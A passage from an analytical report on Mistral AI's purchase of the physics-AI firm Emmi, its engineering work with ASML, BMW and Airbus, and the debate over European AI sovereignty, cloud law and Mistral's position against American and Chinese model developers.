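6. Engineers inspect the solver's results, choose a design to build and add the new runs to the training data.

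The computing takes 65 hours, plus the time to tune the surrogate. A fairer comparison is with a team that uses the same 120 solver runs on designs chosen by experience, because no carmaker would take 104 days to run all 5,000 variants through the solver. The combined service is worth buying if screening 5,000 variants leads to a better final design than the team's judgement would.

That depends on the size of the surrogate's errors. If two variants differ by 5 millimetres in how far the front end crumples, and the surrogate is typically wrong by 17 millimetres, their order in the ranking means little. Running the solver on the 20 finalists will reveal any bad variants among them, but not the good ones that the surrogate wrongly discarded. A careful client would therefore also run the solver on a random sample of the rejected designs.

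*Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design*, a 2026 paper, describes a loop of this kind for a smaller problem: leg injuries to people hit by cars. The loop combines a crash surrogate, a search program, a tool that reshapes the car's geometry and a language model that runs the process. Evaluating a design takes seconds instead of hours. On average, the surrogate accounts for 87% of the variation in the injury measures. It also gives a range for each prediction, which helps engineers decide what to recheck.

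Mistral's own version is less advanced, judging by what is public. In October 2026 Mistral and NVIDIA announced joint work on "closed-loop workflows" that connect simulation, model training and design. They also plan public tests of whether agents can use engineering tools, complete long tasks and get technically correct results. No client has yet published results from the full loop.

### The Applied AI team

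Mistral's Applied AI team connects these parts to a client's software. One job advertisement, *Applied AI, Forward Deployed Machine Learning Engineer, Critical and Sovereign Institutions, EMEA*, covers technical advice before a sale, training models with the client and reporting back to the product and science teams. In another, Mistral seeks a technical lead to work with its most strategic customers "from pre-sales to post-implementation".

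The term "forward deployed" comes from Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose example helps explain the business model. Palantir became known for placing its engineers inside government agencies and companies, where they built tools around the client's data. This work is expensive at first, but it pays off when the engineers notice that several clients need the same thing and the company turns it into a standard product, which it can license without sending as many people.

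Engineers who can install physics models for customers are harder to find than those who install chatbots. Someone installing a chatbot for a bank needs to understand documents and access rights. Someone installing a physics model for a carmaker must also know how the firm builds its meshes, which material data its solver uses and when a plausible prediction is physically impossible. Emmi's 30-odd staff had that experience, which is a good reason to buy the company rather than only copy its published methods.

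### ASML

ASML has the longest record with Mistral in this field, and most of it predates Emmi. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and signed a long-term agreement with it to explore AI in ASML's products, research and operations (ASML, 2025). *ASML partners with Mistral AI* (van Gerven, 2025) quotes Fouquet as saying that the partnership went "beyond a traditional vendor-client relationship". Because ASML partly owns Mistral, its praise is weaker evidence than an unconnected client's would be.

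In April 2026, a month before the Emmi deal, Mistral (2026) listed the first uses, all of them tasks for language models: agents that looked for software faults, models that searched machine logs for the causes of breakdowns, and tools that drafted technical documentation.

In June, ASML (2026) published results in an account of its talk at Mistral's summit. In early pilots with Mistral, AI diagnosis found certain faults more than 70% faster and matched the engineers' accuracy. A ten-hour search would now take about three hours if "70% faster" means 70% less time, or almost six if it means 1.7 times the speed. ASML did not say how many faults it tested or how often they occur, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure. It is still the clearest measurement that any of Mistral's large industrial clients has published.

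Mistral also helps ASML correct chip patterns. Light distorts the tiny patterns that ASML's machines print, so software alters the original pattern in advance to compensate. ASML has used AI for this for more than a decade. In January 2026, again before the Emmi deal, it completed early validation of a new generative tool with one of its customers. ASML and Mistral are also working on the inspection of printed chips. ASML also reports that AI has helped its engineers explore more than 12,000 designs, but it does not credit Mistral with this or say whether any of the designs were better.

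The work closest to Emmi's expertise is newer. Mistral said at the May summit that ASML had "started working" with it on high-performance parts, surrogate models and control loops, which measure a machine's behaviour and keep correcting it. Neither company has published results from this work.

ASML also increased its commitment in August, when it became one of five organisations to buy several years of computing from data centres that Mistral had yet to build, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*. The purchase suggests that ASML expects to keep using AI heavily, though it does not show that physics models are the reason.

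### BMW

BMW and Mistral announced a partnership on crash simulation in May 2026. They are using BMW's archive and Mistral's skill in training models to build what BMW calls a Large Industry Model, which learns from engineering data instead of general text. According to Quartz (2026), the partnership aims to improve quality, accuracy and speed in complex safety testing. The press release contains no contract value, deadline or measured result.

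In July, BMW Group (2026) gave its goal as analysing virtual crash tests faster, with a model that can identify where a structure absorbs energy and which anomalies deserve a closer look. The motoring site Tarmac Life's *BMW is teaching AI how cars crash* describes a demonstration of a "Crash Intelligence" assistant that finds and summarises relevant simulations when engineers ask questions in ordinary language. Much of the coverage gives the broader impression that BMW is replacing its solver with a surrogate. Le Monde Informatique's *BMW s'appuie sur Mistral pour simuler ses crash tests*, for example, describes the first step as using AI to simulate impacts.

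Such an assistant could save a good deal of time, but it works on simulations that BMW has already run and does not predict new ones. Mistral could probably have built it without Emmi. Mistral likewise describes the BMW project as "multimodal reasoning models", meaning models that work with several kinds of data, such as text and images.

The project may be moving towards prediction. In September Mistral described its work with BMW as "crash simulations and engineering AI". The archive would be excellent training data for a surrogate model. LeMagIT's *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests* reports that BMW is integrating the analysis model into its work and is already considering aerodynamics, robotics and production. Neither company has said that BMW uses Crashtral.

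### Airbus and the other clients

The Airbus agreement of 28 May 2026 has the clearest commercial terms. Airbus will buy licences for Mistral's full range of products and can run them on its own premises or in clouds it trusts (Airbus, 2026). It also gets access to Mistral's leading researchers and influence over the company's product plans. That influence is valuable to Airbus, but Mistral could end up spending time on features that only Airbus needs.

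Airbus lists four "potential areas" for the work: automated production of technical documents, engineering and design, AI on board aircraft and spacecraft, and military uses such as cyber investigation. It says some of the work has begun but doesn't specify which. Only engineering and design, which includes AI-driven simulation to improve aircraft parts, clearly needs what Emmi brought to Mistral. Airbus has published no measurements. Still, the agreement shows how physics AI could pay for itself indirectly, by helping to persuade a manufacturer to license Mistral's other products.

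The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* names the French electricity company EDF and the shipping group CMA CGM as launch customers, and adds that CMA CGM had already been a client for over a year. Mistral also names Siemens Energy and the aircraft engine maker Safran as partners. Stellantis's test of Crashtral is the most direct trial of the new physics work, but the carmaker has not released results.

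In December Mistral, founded in 2023, said that ten leading manufacturers had chosen it for engineering AI in 2026, including five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies. But these are agreements, and a large manufacturer can sign them with several suppliers while it decides which to use. As The Next Web points out, Airbus, BMW and EDF have their own substantial AI programmes, and Mistral's tools may end up running beside them as pilots.

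### The Munich hub

Mistral opened a hub in Munich on 28 September 2026. It already listed the city among its offices in May, but the hub adds research teams for physics AI and industrial AI, and engineers who work directly with clients. Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026) names BMW and Siemens Energy as the first of these clients. The announcement also says that more than 30 Emmi physicists, researchers and engineers had joined the company, as planned.

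The hub's most distinctive research is a partnership with the Technical University of Munich and its professor Nikolaus Adams. The partners want to build digital twins for car aerodynamics by combining live readings from the university's wind tunnel with simulations run in advance. The tunnel's sensors measure the real flow at a limited number of points, while the simulations cover the whole flow but rely on the solver's approximations. A model that combined the two could estimate the flow between the sensors and correct the simulation where the measurements disagree with it.

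A digital twin that uses sensor readings would go beyond AB-UPT, which takes none, and could give Mistral something to sell after a product has been designed. A carmaker designs a new model every few years, but a turbine operator could use a twin every day. The partnership has not yet published results.

### Revenue and the price of Emmi

An analysis Sacra wrote after Mistral bought Koyeb in February 2026 puts Mistral's revenue at $400 million a year, or about €350 million at the exchange rate O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand used in September. Mistral's target is more than €1 billion, nearly three times as much.

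Mistral has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from industry. According to The Next Web, it gave no contract values, scale of deployment or revenue target for its industrial line when it launched the line. To grow from €350 million to its company-wide target of €1 billion, Mistral needs another €650 million in annual revenue. If industry supplied a quarter of that, ten large clients would have to pay an average of about €16 million a year each. A company like Airbus could conceivably pay that much if it licensed the full range and also rented computing, but it is a lot for crash prediction alone.

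The purchase itself would take less to pay off. To earn back a price of €300 million in five years, Emmi's technology would have to bring in €60 million a year after the cost of serving clients, or €6 million from each of ten clients. But €6 million is still most of the $8 million that a surrogate saved the carmaker in the earlier example, so Mistral cannot easily justify the price by selling cheaper simulation. It needs clients who will pay for better products and earlier launches, or who will buy its other services because physics models come with them.

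### Can the work be reused?

Projects like these are hard to repeat for other clients. Each manufacturer has its own software, materials and safety rules, so a supplier that starts from scratch every time needs more engineers for every new client. Its costs grow with its revenue, and investors usually value such a business as a consultancy. Confidentiality makes this worse, because Mistral cannot reuse one carmaker's data for another.

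Mistral answers that much of the work carries over even when the data does not. Emmi AI (2026) wrote on the day of the sale that its methods "generalize across engineering verticals with minimal structural intervention". Mistral goes further in a recruitment notice for physics researchers, where it seeks ways to make a single foundation model transfer across diverse engineering tasks. Even if Brandstetter's doubts about a single model are right, what his team learned about representing shapes, training models and checking their output could apply in other industries, as Dotson reports.

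Crashtral supports the more modest version, since it more than halved the number of simulations needed for an unfamiliar truck. But staff may be the largest cost of a bespoke project. If the Linz office grows to 50 people, as Brandstetter expects, and all of them work on client projects, it could run five projects at a time with ten people on each. It could run 16 if shared models and tools cut the number needed per project to three.

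The public tests that Mistral and NVIDIA are planning will help buyers compare accuracy but will not show whether the business scales. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many months of engineers' time Mistral spends on its fifth crash client compared with its first, and whether clients renew their licences after those engineers leave. The easiest figure to publish would be the split of industrial revenue between licences and services. Mistral would be selling a product if the licence share rose as it added clients, but running an engineering consultancy with very good software if services revenue grew just as fast.

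## The sovereignty case: a European route between the United States and China

People who see the purchase as a step towards sovereignty also think it matters that the supplier is European, because engineering is one of Europe's strengths and most of the AI Europe uses comes from abroad. The commercial argument doesn't depend on this, since an American company with good physicists could sell BMW the same surrogate models.

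The French technology site FrenchWeb took this view in the title of its article on the deal, *Face aux États-Unis et à la Chine, Mistral cherche son propre modèle d'IA et fait l'acquisition d'Emmi AI* ("Facing the United States and China, Mistral seeks its own model of AI and acquires Emmi AI"). A second title, *De l'IA générative à l'ingénierie industrielle*, calls the move from generative AI to industrial engineering Mistral's new bet. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026), an analysis from October, links to both articles and calls it "vital" for Mistral to refine its position against better-funded and often more advanced rivals. FrenchWeb's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) argues that controlling more layers of the stack gives Mistral a bigger market, but also more costs, competitors and dependencies.

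Mensch made his own version of the case on 12 May 2026, a week before the deal, when he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that Europe obviously could not compete in AI without relying on companies from elsewhere. He asked deputies to think of sovereignty as leverage instead of isolation, arguing that a region can bargain in a dispute if it makes and exports some digital services, because it then has something to withhold. He did not mention Emmi, but he described running a simulation tool many times so that a model learns the physics behind it.

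Mensch also made an economic argument. Mistral spends the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI, and he expected all of Europe to do so within three or four years, at a cost of about €1 trillion a year. If Europe imported all of that AI, the money would pay for research elsewhere. His numbers are rough. Later in the hearing he multiplied 400 million people by €10,000 each and got €8 trillion, but the correct total is €4 trillion. The EU has only about 200 million people in work, which would make it €2 trillion. Even €1 trillion would be a very large import bill, but that estimate is based on one AI company's spending.

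### Sovereignty, layer by layer

"Sovereign" can describe a company's owners, its servers or its legal position, and a service can be sovereign in one respect and dependent in another. It is more useful to ask a separate question about each layer:

| Question | What a cautious European manufacturer would want | What buying Emmi changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | Owners that no foreign company or state controls | Emmi gets a French parent instead of an American or Asian one |
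| Whose law reaches the data? | No supplier that a foreign court can order to hand it over | Nothing directly |
| Who holds the weights? | A copy on the manufacturer's own machines | A European company can offer physics models that clients keep |
| Who runs the data centre? | The manufacturer or a European operator | Nothing |
| Who makes the chips? | Several suppliers, at least one of them European | Nothing |
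| Who could cut off supply? | Nobody, or nobody at short notice | A physics model on the client's machines would outlast a dispute with its supplier |

The purchase helps with ownership, model weights and the risk of a cut-off, but it adds nothing to Europe's supply of data centres or processors. Mistral runs its models on chips from NVIDIA, an American company.

A cut-off would take effect faster for hosted models than for chips. A company that uses a model on someone else's server loses it the same day. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign users' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to FrenchWeb's *IA : l’Europe n’a plus un problème de diagnostic* (2026). A company that has downloaded the weights keeps the model but may get no new versions. Chips already installed in a data centre also keep working after an export ban, although the operator cannot expand or easily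 replace broken parts. A manufacturer could therefore accept relying on American chips for a few years but refuse to rely on an American-hosted model at all.

Mensch's idea of leverage applies best to chips. Europe has no large maker of AI processors, but every manufacturer of the most advanced chips needs ASML's machines. This gives Europe some bargaining power, though less than it seems, because the machines contain American parts and the US government has used that to influence where ASML can sell them.

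### The CLOUD Act and unreleased designs

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, followed a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland and refused to give to US investigators. Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction, such as an American company, must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order. As Migliorisi explains in *Possible breakthrough*, this applies even to data stored in Europe.

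Investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of files, and the provider can challenge it. The Act serves criminal investigations and does not give anyone the right to pass a European company's designs to its American competitors.

A manufacturer still has reasons to worry. US authorities do investigate large exporters. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations by French, British and American authorities. A US court can also forbid a provider to tell its customer about an order, which leaves the customer unable to contest it. American intelligence agencies have separate powers to collect foreigners' data from US providers without an individual warrant. An unreleased design is worth most while it is secret, so by the time a firm learns of a disclosure, the design has already lost some of its value.

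Encryption helps less with AI than with storage. A carmaker can encrypt its archive and keep the key, so the cloud provider can't read the files. But to train a surrogate, the computer has to work on the actual shape of the car, so whoever runs the machine can usually read the data. Some newer processors reduce this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory. The trained model is sensitive too, because anyone who obtained a surrogate tuned on 100 variants of an unreleased car could query it to find out how the car behaves in a crash.

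A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that the company could not guarantee data sovereignty under the US CLOUD Act. Techzine's *Airbus wants to migrate critical apps to sovereign European cloud* reports the admission but wrongly places it in a French court.

Choosing a European supplier reduces the exposure but doesn't end it. The Act can reach foreign companies that fall under US jurisdiction. Mistral has an office in San Francisco and sells to American customers, so a US court might claim authority over data that Mistral hosts. A supplier, whether European or American, has nothing to hand over if the client runs the model on its own machines and gives the supplier no remote access. Where a model runs therefore matters more for keeping designs secret than where its developer is based. Mistral's advantage is that it routinely sells models for clients to run themselves,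 while the leading American developers mostly do not.

### The American model: distribution

European companies usually get American AI through software they already pay for. Their staff have accounts with Microsoft, Amazon or Google, their security departments have approved the service, and much of their data is stored there. They can add an AI model to their existing contract with little effort, whereas a new supplier may face months of checks.

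Mensch told the inquiry that American hyperscalers supply 80% of Europe's digital services. Their three largest clouds also take most of Europe's AI market, according to cafetech, in *Les nouvelles ambitions de Mistral*. AI developers also distribute their models through other companies' software. In October 2026, OpenAI extended a partnership that puts its GPT-6 models into the work tools of Atlassian, an Australian-American software company. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand report in *La Machine #86* that France's competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already control more than 84% of the market for AI agents. They also cite an estimate that the five big hyperscalers have $1.65 trillion in future commitments to build AI infrastructure.

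Mensch traced this strength to the American home market. A start-up there sells first to other start-ups, then to very large American companies that buy quickly. By the time it exports to Europe, it is already big and can buy the few local firms with similar skills. A European start-up faces smaller customers, some 20 languages and 27 sets of national rules. For example, Mensch counted about 60 telecoms operators in Europe and three in the United States, where each operator can spend far more on a new technology.

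Mistral competes with American companies but also distributes its models through them. In July it agreed to supply Microsoft with computing capacity in Europe, and Microsoft agreed to promote Mistral's models in its own products. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand call this a "striking twist" in the sovereignty debate. The deal could count as leverage by Mensch's standard, since Microsoft now needs something from Mistral, but it also makes Mistral's income depend on an American customer.

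### The Chinese model: a domestic stack

China has tried to build every layer at home. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of NVIDIA's best AI chips to China, on terms that have changed several times. The Chinese government has responded by backing domestic processors, especially Huawei's Ascend series. Alibaba and other Chinese companies run large clouds, and the state promotes AI in factories. Its "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, aims for more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027. This gives Chinese developers a large home market, which Mensch says Europe lacks.

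Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their strongest models. FrenchWeb names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai as the developers to beat in open-weight AI, and concludes that openness alone no longer sets Mistral apart. This complicates the sovereignty case, because a German manufacturer can download a Chinese model, run it on its own servers and keep its designs out of reach of any foreign court. That arrangement does as well as using a Mistral model on the table's questions about law, weights and data centres, and may cost less. It does worse on ownership and future supply, and the manufacturer has to trust that a developer under the authority of the Chinese state has not built in hidden weaknesses.

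Future supply became less certain in October 2026, when China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

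The draft would let European firms keep existing models but give Beijing more say over the export of future ones. A manufacturer that built its engineering tools around a Chinese model series could find that the next version needed a licence. China could gain the power to restrict Europe's access to new models, as the United States can already do with hosted models and chips.

Europe cannot easily copy either system. It has no hyperscaler with a captive base of office software customers, and no single government that can coordinate chips, electricity and public procurement under one plan.

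### Why industry might be Europe's opening

European makers of cars, aircraft and machines own many of the best archives of engineering data. AI companies cannot collect this data from the public internet, and the manufacturers decide who may train on it. Their engineers also know which results to trust, and a model cannot learn that from the files alone.

Mensch also thinks these customers are easier to keep. He told the inquiry that selling in Europe is slow because the market is fragmented, but that European companies are more open to long partnerships, especially in industry, where the continent has many leading firms. He argued that American rivals cannot really replicate these partnerships, which makes the income from them easier to defend. The Next Web made a similar point about Mistral's industrial launch, saying the company relies on European manufacturers and "European policy sensibilities"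 for protection from competitors.

Mensch also argued that Europe should start with the most profitable service. Ordinary cloud hosting has thin margins, so a small provider that starts there never earns enough to catch up. By his estimate, a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $10 billion a year over five years and brings in about $20 billion a year. A company can use that margin to fund research and add the simpler cloud services later. Electricity is only about 10% of the cost of AI output, so Europe would keep little of the value if it supplied only the power. Physics AI fits this argument because an engineering model should sell for more than generic text.

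The weak point is that the manufacturers, not Mistral, own the data. BMW can let Mistral train on its archive, but it could equally hire an American company or build its own team. Europe's data therefore gives bargaining power to its carmakers first, and they may use it to play suppliers off against each other. Because the carmakers also compete among themselves, there is no shared pool of European engineering data for a European AI company to train on. Mistral trained Crashtral, for example, on vehicle models from American public sources.

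The pitch to industry also predates the Emmi deal. In July 2024, Dassault Systèmes (2024), a French maker of design and simulation software, announced that it would offer Mistral's language models on its own sovereign cloud and promised to protect clients' intellectual property. Emmi gave Mistral a stronger product to sell on those terms. Advantage Austria called the purchase a substantial investment in Europe's independence from American AI.

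### European policy in late 2026

The main proposal is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission published on 3 June 2026, two weeks after the Emmi announcement. Its aims include tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) and reducing dependence on foreign clouds. European providers held about 29% of their home market in 2017, and their share has fallen since, according to Commission figures cited by Inside Global Tech (2026).

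Governments would have to assess how much sovereignty each critical public service needs and choose cloud providers accordingly. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the four levels:

| Level | Main requirement | Questions from the earlier table that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | Location of the data centre, though not who runs it |
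| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | Foreign law and cut-offs |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and personnel | Ownership and operation |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU | All of them, including chips |

An American hyperscaler with a data centre in Ireland should be able to meet the first level. A strict reading of the fourth could exclude almost every provider, because European clouds also run on American processors. Much of the Act's effect will depend on how many services governments place at each level.

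The Commission presented the Act with an open-source strategy and a revised Chips Act, which is meant to make it easier for the EU to invest directly in cross-border semiconductor projects. The cloud proposal includes an "open source first" rule for public purchases, which Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls a structural challenge to proprietary software companies. Open weights are not the same as open source, so Mistral might benefit only if lawmakers treat them as equivalent.

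All of this is still a proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November. Several organisations in the EU support it, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Member states and the Parliament must both approve it. A Reuters report on Euronext's website warned of a possible backlash from Washington.

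Some European critics think the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, published by the digital-rights group Open Future on 3 November 2026, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude that the rules are more likely to "preserve the status quo" than to help build a European alternative. They argue that the Commission treats dependence as a problem of information security, and that its legal test, whether a service helps preserve public order, would leave out too many public activities.

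Mistral has lobbied on the same question. At the May hearing its public affairs director, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, said that a sovereign cloud should require proof that no foreign entity controls the company and that US law never applies to the data, and that a local subsidiary should not be enough. She also backed a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing. Mensch was sceptical of regulation as a defence, because large American companies can absorb the cost of complying more easily than start-ups. He wanted public orders instead, and estimated that they already supplied about 20% of Mistral's software revenue.

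The law would affect the Emmi deal indirectly, because its sovereignty levels apply to public bodies and Emmi's natural customers are private manufacturers. It would not stop BMW from running crash models on an American cloud. But it could help by paying for data centres, giving private buyers a standard to copy, and increasing demand from defence ministries, whose contractors include companies like Airbus.

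### Airbus and Scaleway

Without waiting for the law, Airbus was preparing in late 2025 to move some of its most important software to a European cloud. Kunert's *Airbus to migrate critical apps to a sovereign Euro cloud* put the contract at more than €50 million and reported that Airbus saw an 80% chance of finding a suitable provider. Catherine Jestin, who runs Airbus's digital operations, said some of the information was extremely sensitive for Europe and its member states.

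On 16 July 2026 Airbus chose Scaleway, the cloud business of the French telecoms group Iliad. Airbus had assessed more than 150 technical and legal requirements, according to Marchandon and Lo Nostro's *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push*. Jestin said the legal ones included protection from foreign laws and from a "kill switch", the ability of a supplier or government to turn the service off. Scaleway (2026) groups the criteria into technical capability, reliable operation and legal safeguards. Jurisdiction was therefore a formal part of the evaluation, as InfoQ's *Airbus Makes Protection from Extraterritorial Law a Scored Criterion* (2026) points out.

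Airbus will move about 70 critical applications by the end of 2028, and the programme could cover up to 900 over five or six years. The applications include software for aircraft design, engineering and production, some of which now runs on Amazon's cloud, according to *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The contract also helped Mistral, whose models already ran on Scaleway's infrastructure. Jestin said this would speed up Airbus's use of AI. Airbus had signed its own agreement with Mistral in May, and can now run a French model in a French cloud. This resolves the concerns about data law, weights and the data centre much better than an American service would. Airbus still depends on NVIDIA for chips, because Scaleway uses its processors too.

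Airbus still uses American companies for some work. Scaleway says its service complements Airbus's existing clouds. Airbus (2026) says it prefers sovereign services for military work and critical intellectual property, and otherwise weighs sovereignty against the best technology available. It uses Mistral for sensitive tasks and Google for everyday AI.

### Is sovereignty only a sales slogan?

Companies and politicians use the word "sovereignty" loosely. Mistral promoted its September funding round with a promise to make sovereign AI the new technological frontier, and Baba Aissa (2026) repeated the term "sovereign AI" in the headline *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine*. The Commission is hardly more precise. Szczepanski (2026) summarized its Cloud and AI Development Act in the title *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*.

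Survey results suggest that most buyers put other criteria ahead of sovereignty. After the US government suspended access to the Anthropic models in June, the consultancy Sia and the pollster OpinionWay questioned about 1,000 French business leaders. FrenchWeb reports that 73% said the suspension had not changed their position. Sovereignty received 11% of mentions as a criterion for choosing AI, only two points more than before. FrenchWeb argues that this is because companies choose on performance, price, speed and available skills, and cannot pay for Europe's industrial policy on their own.

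However, the survey covered firms of all sizes, and most of them have no secret aircraft designs to protect. Some of the 73% may already have preferred European suppliers. The survey is good evidence about the general market, but not about the few dozen large manufacturers that might buy physics models.

Public institutions are inconsistent too. The European Parliament is building an AI platform for its members and staff with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as Mistral, though it will handle more sensitive work on its own systems. The International Criminal Court took a firmer line, saying in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft products with European ones, citing sovereignty (The Deep Dive, 2025). Its chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions, according to Red Hot Cyber, although Microsoft denies suspending services to the court.

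Airbus is the best evidence that an industrial buyer will act on the sovereignty case. It ran a tender, made legal protection one of the criteria and committed to moving working software, which is expensive and risky. But €50 million is less than a thousandth of Airbus's annual revenue, and 70 applications are about 8% of the 900 it might eventually move. Airbus has not published the final price or the losing bids, so outsiders cannot tell whether it paid more for a European provider than an American one would have charged.

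Careful buyers tend to pay for sovereignty where a leak or a cut-off would do serious damage, and use American services for the rest. That market is smaller than the speeches suggest, but it includes crash models and wing designs. Mistral's physics models would still have to be more accurate than competing models, because a manufacturer can also protect its designs by running another supplier's model on its own machines.

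## The sceptical case: a specialist among stronger rivals

Sceptics doubt that Mistral can beat competing models in engineering, because it has already fallen behind in general language models, where it set out to rival OpenAI in 2023. According to *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* ("What became of the French start-up Mistral AI?"), an article on the programmers' site Developpez.com, Mistral lost ground to American and Chinese companies because it lacked computing power and money, and became a specialist in European digital sovereignty.

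Rankings published less than three weeks before the Emmi announcement support this account. On 30 April 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis reviewed the best open-weight models in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The top three were all Chinese. Models from Moonshot and Xiaomi scored 54 and one from DeepSeek scored 52, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mistral had released Medium 3.5 that month. On the harder index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, Medium 3.5 scores 5, while the leaders score around 60.

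Computing power explains much of the gap. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the company trained its latest large model on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Stock presented this as a sign of efficiency, but a sceptic would reply that a laboratory with less computing power trains weaker models, sells fewer of them and has less to spend on the next cluster.

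Physics models such as AB-UPT and Crashtral need so little computing that a company short of processors would naturally choose to work on them. A sceptic would object that this also makes the field as easy for everyone else to enter as it is for Mistral.

### A defeat or a sensible move?

Few named critics call the Emmi purchase a defeat. Most of the harsh criticism concerns Mistral's language models. Nolan writes that the company has struggled to keep pace with American laboratories, and in an earlier article, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026), she describes it as still trying to reach the frontier and relying on American technology to do so. The Developpez.com article comes closest to describing a defeat, since it presents Mistral's new identity as the result of losing the old contest, although it also reports that the company's revenue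 is growing.

The columnist Matt Asay accepts the same facts but draws a more favourable conclusion. In Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* ("Has Mistral already lost, or worked out where to reposition itself?"), a French adaptation of his column from June 2026, he admits that he had not thought about the company for a year or more. He writes that Mistral would not be the one to bet on if AI were only a race to build the biggest and most versatile model. But he expects companies to start demanding the security, predictability and control they get from other software, and he thinks Mistral has a real advantage there. Asay discloses that Mistral's new marketing chief, Brian Hall, once hired him at Amazon's cloud business.

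Paul Murphy, an early investor in Mistral, goes further and denies that there was a race to lose. He told Butcher (2026), in *Mistral’s first investor says it is “uniquely positioned” as a Western counterpart*, that the needs of businesses matter, not OpenAI's and Anthropic's benchmark scores. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Jo Caudron, a Belgian author with no such stake, argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe as a whole should leave the contest for the most powerful models and aim for the most useful ones. On his view, a European company that specialised in engineering would be doing what the whole continent should do.

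Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, rejects that advice. In October he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it quit frontier AI, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Mistral released its largest general model so far that same month and is still spending money on such models, so it has not literally retreated from them. This exposes it to a different criticism, that it is trying to compete in two expensive contests with less money than its rivals have for one.

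FrenchWeb defends the combination, arguing that a competitive general model gives Mistral more freedom to adapt its products to particular needs. It also argues that the model makes Mistral's computing service more credible, because the company trains models on the same machines it offers customers. Both advantages depend on how good the general model is.

### Where Mistral Large 4 stands

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral said the model significantly outperformed every open-weight model from the United States or Europe, a comparison that leaves out Chinese models.

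Early coverage could make the same result sound like a triumph or a disappointment. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranked France third in the world for the strength of its AI models. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' older index, behind open models from four Chinese companies. Both are correct. A country ranking counts only each country's best model, so France can rank third even if several Chinese models are well ahead of its best one.

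On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that index with a harder one, in which office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. Scores fell for all models, so Large 4's new score of 26 does not mean that the model got worse.

| Model | Developer | Open weights? | Score on the new index | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | No | 65 | November 2026 |
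| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | No | 62 | 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google (US) | No | 60 | 17 November |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Yes, since 4 November | 46 | 27 October |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Yes | 32 | 27 October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Yes | 32 | 27 October |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Yes | 26 | November |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral (France) | Yes | 5 | November |

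The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Mistral's two scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is its predecessor's 57 plus the five-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

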